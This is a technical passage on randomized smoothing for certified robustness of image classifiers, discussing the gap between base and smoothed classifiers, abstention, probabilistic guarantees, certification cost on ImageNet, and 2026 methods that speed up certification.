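The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be much more fragile. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number x and outputs "positive" unless x is between 0.1 and 0.11. At x = 0, its robust radius is 0.1. But with σ = 0.5, about 99.2% of the noisy copies of x are classified as positive, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 1.2.

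The usual reply is to use the smoothed classifier for predictions as well. This is a good answer, but every prediction then needs a vote among noisy copies of the image, and a vote with few copies may be too close to call. Cohen and colleagues use a statistical test that abstains unless one class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The program will then often abstain, even though the smoothed classifier's true prediction stays the same.

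Another objection is that the guarantee is only probabilistic. With α = 0.1%, certifying 50,000 images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. For this reason, Jin and colleagues classify smoothing as approximate rather than exact or conservative. Even the high-probability guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.

Reducing the risk of a false certificate, α, shrinks the largest certifiable radius only slightly. With 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces that radius from 1.91 to 1.82. For most uses, a failure rate that low matters less than the method's other limits, but a user who needs a strict proof still has to use a deterministic verifier.

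### The cost of certification

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics processor (GPU). *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in the standard test set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, so researchers usually certify only a few hundred.

Denoising with a diffusion model makes each sample slower to classify. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image for denoising and classification, in batches of 32. At that rate, 10,000 noisy copies take about four hours if the figure is the time per copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time per batch.

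Prediction needs far fewer samples than certification. Using 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues classified each ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy. Computing the radius doesn't change how robust the smoothed classifier is, so a user can predict with few samples and certify only the images whose radius matters. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes adaptive methods that fix the required radius in advance and stop sampling once it is clear whether the image meets it.

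Several methods from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling:

- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* estimates the vote by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the input. It reports certification almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing.
- *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote probabilities, then uses held-out data to correct the predicted radii so that they are valid with high probability.
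- *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces sampling with a predicted certificate. In its ImageNet test at a radius of 0.14, the number of network runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 were for the vote and one was for the certificate.

The saving in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* comes with a weaker guarantee. Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate for each input, whereas the predicted certificate limits the error rate only on average over inputs. Its errors could therefore concentrate on one kind of image, and an attacker who can choose which images to target could look for that kind.
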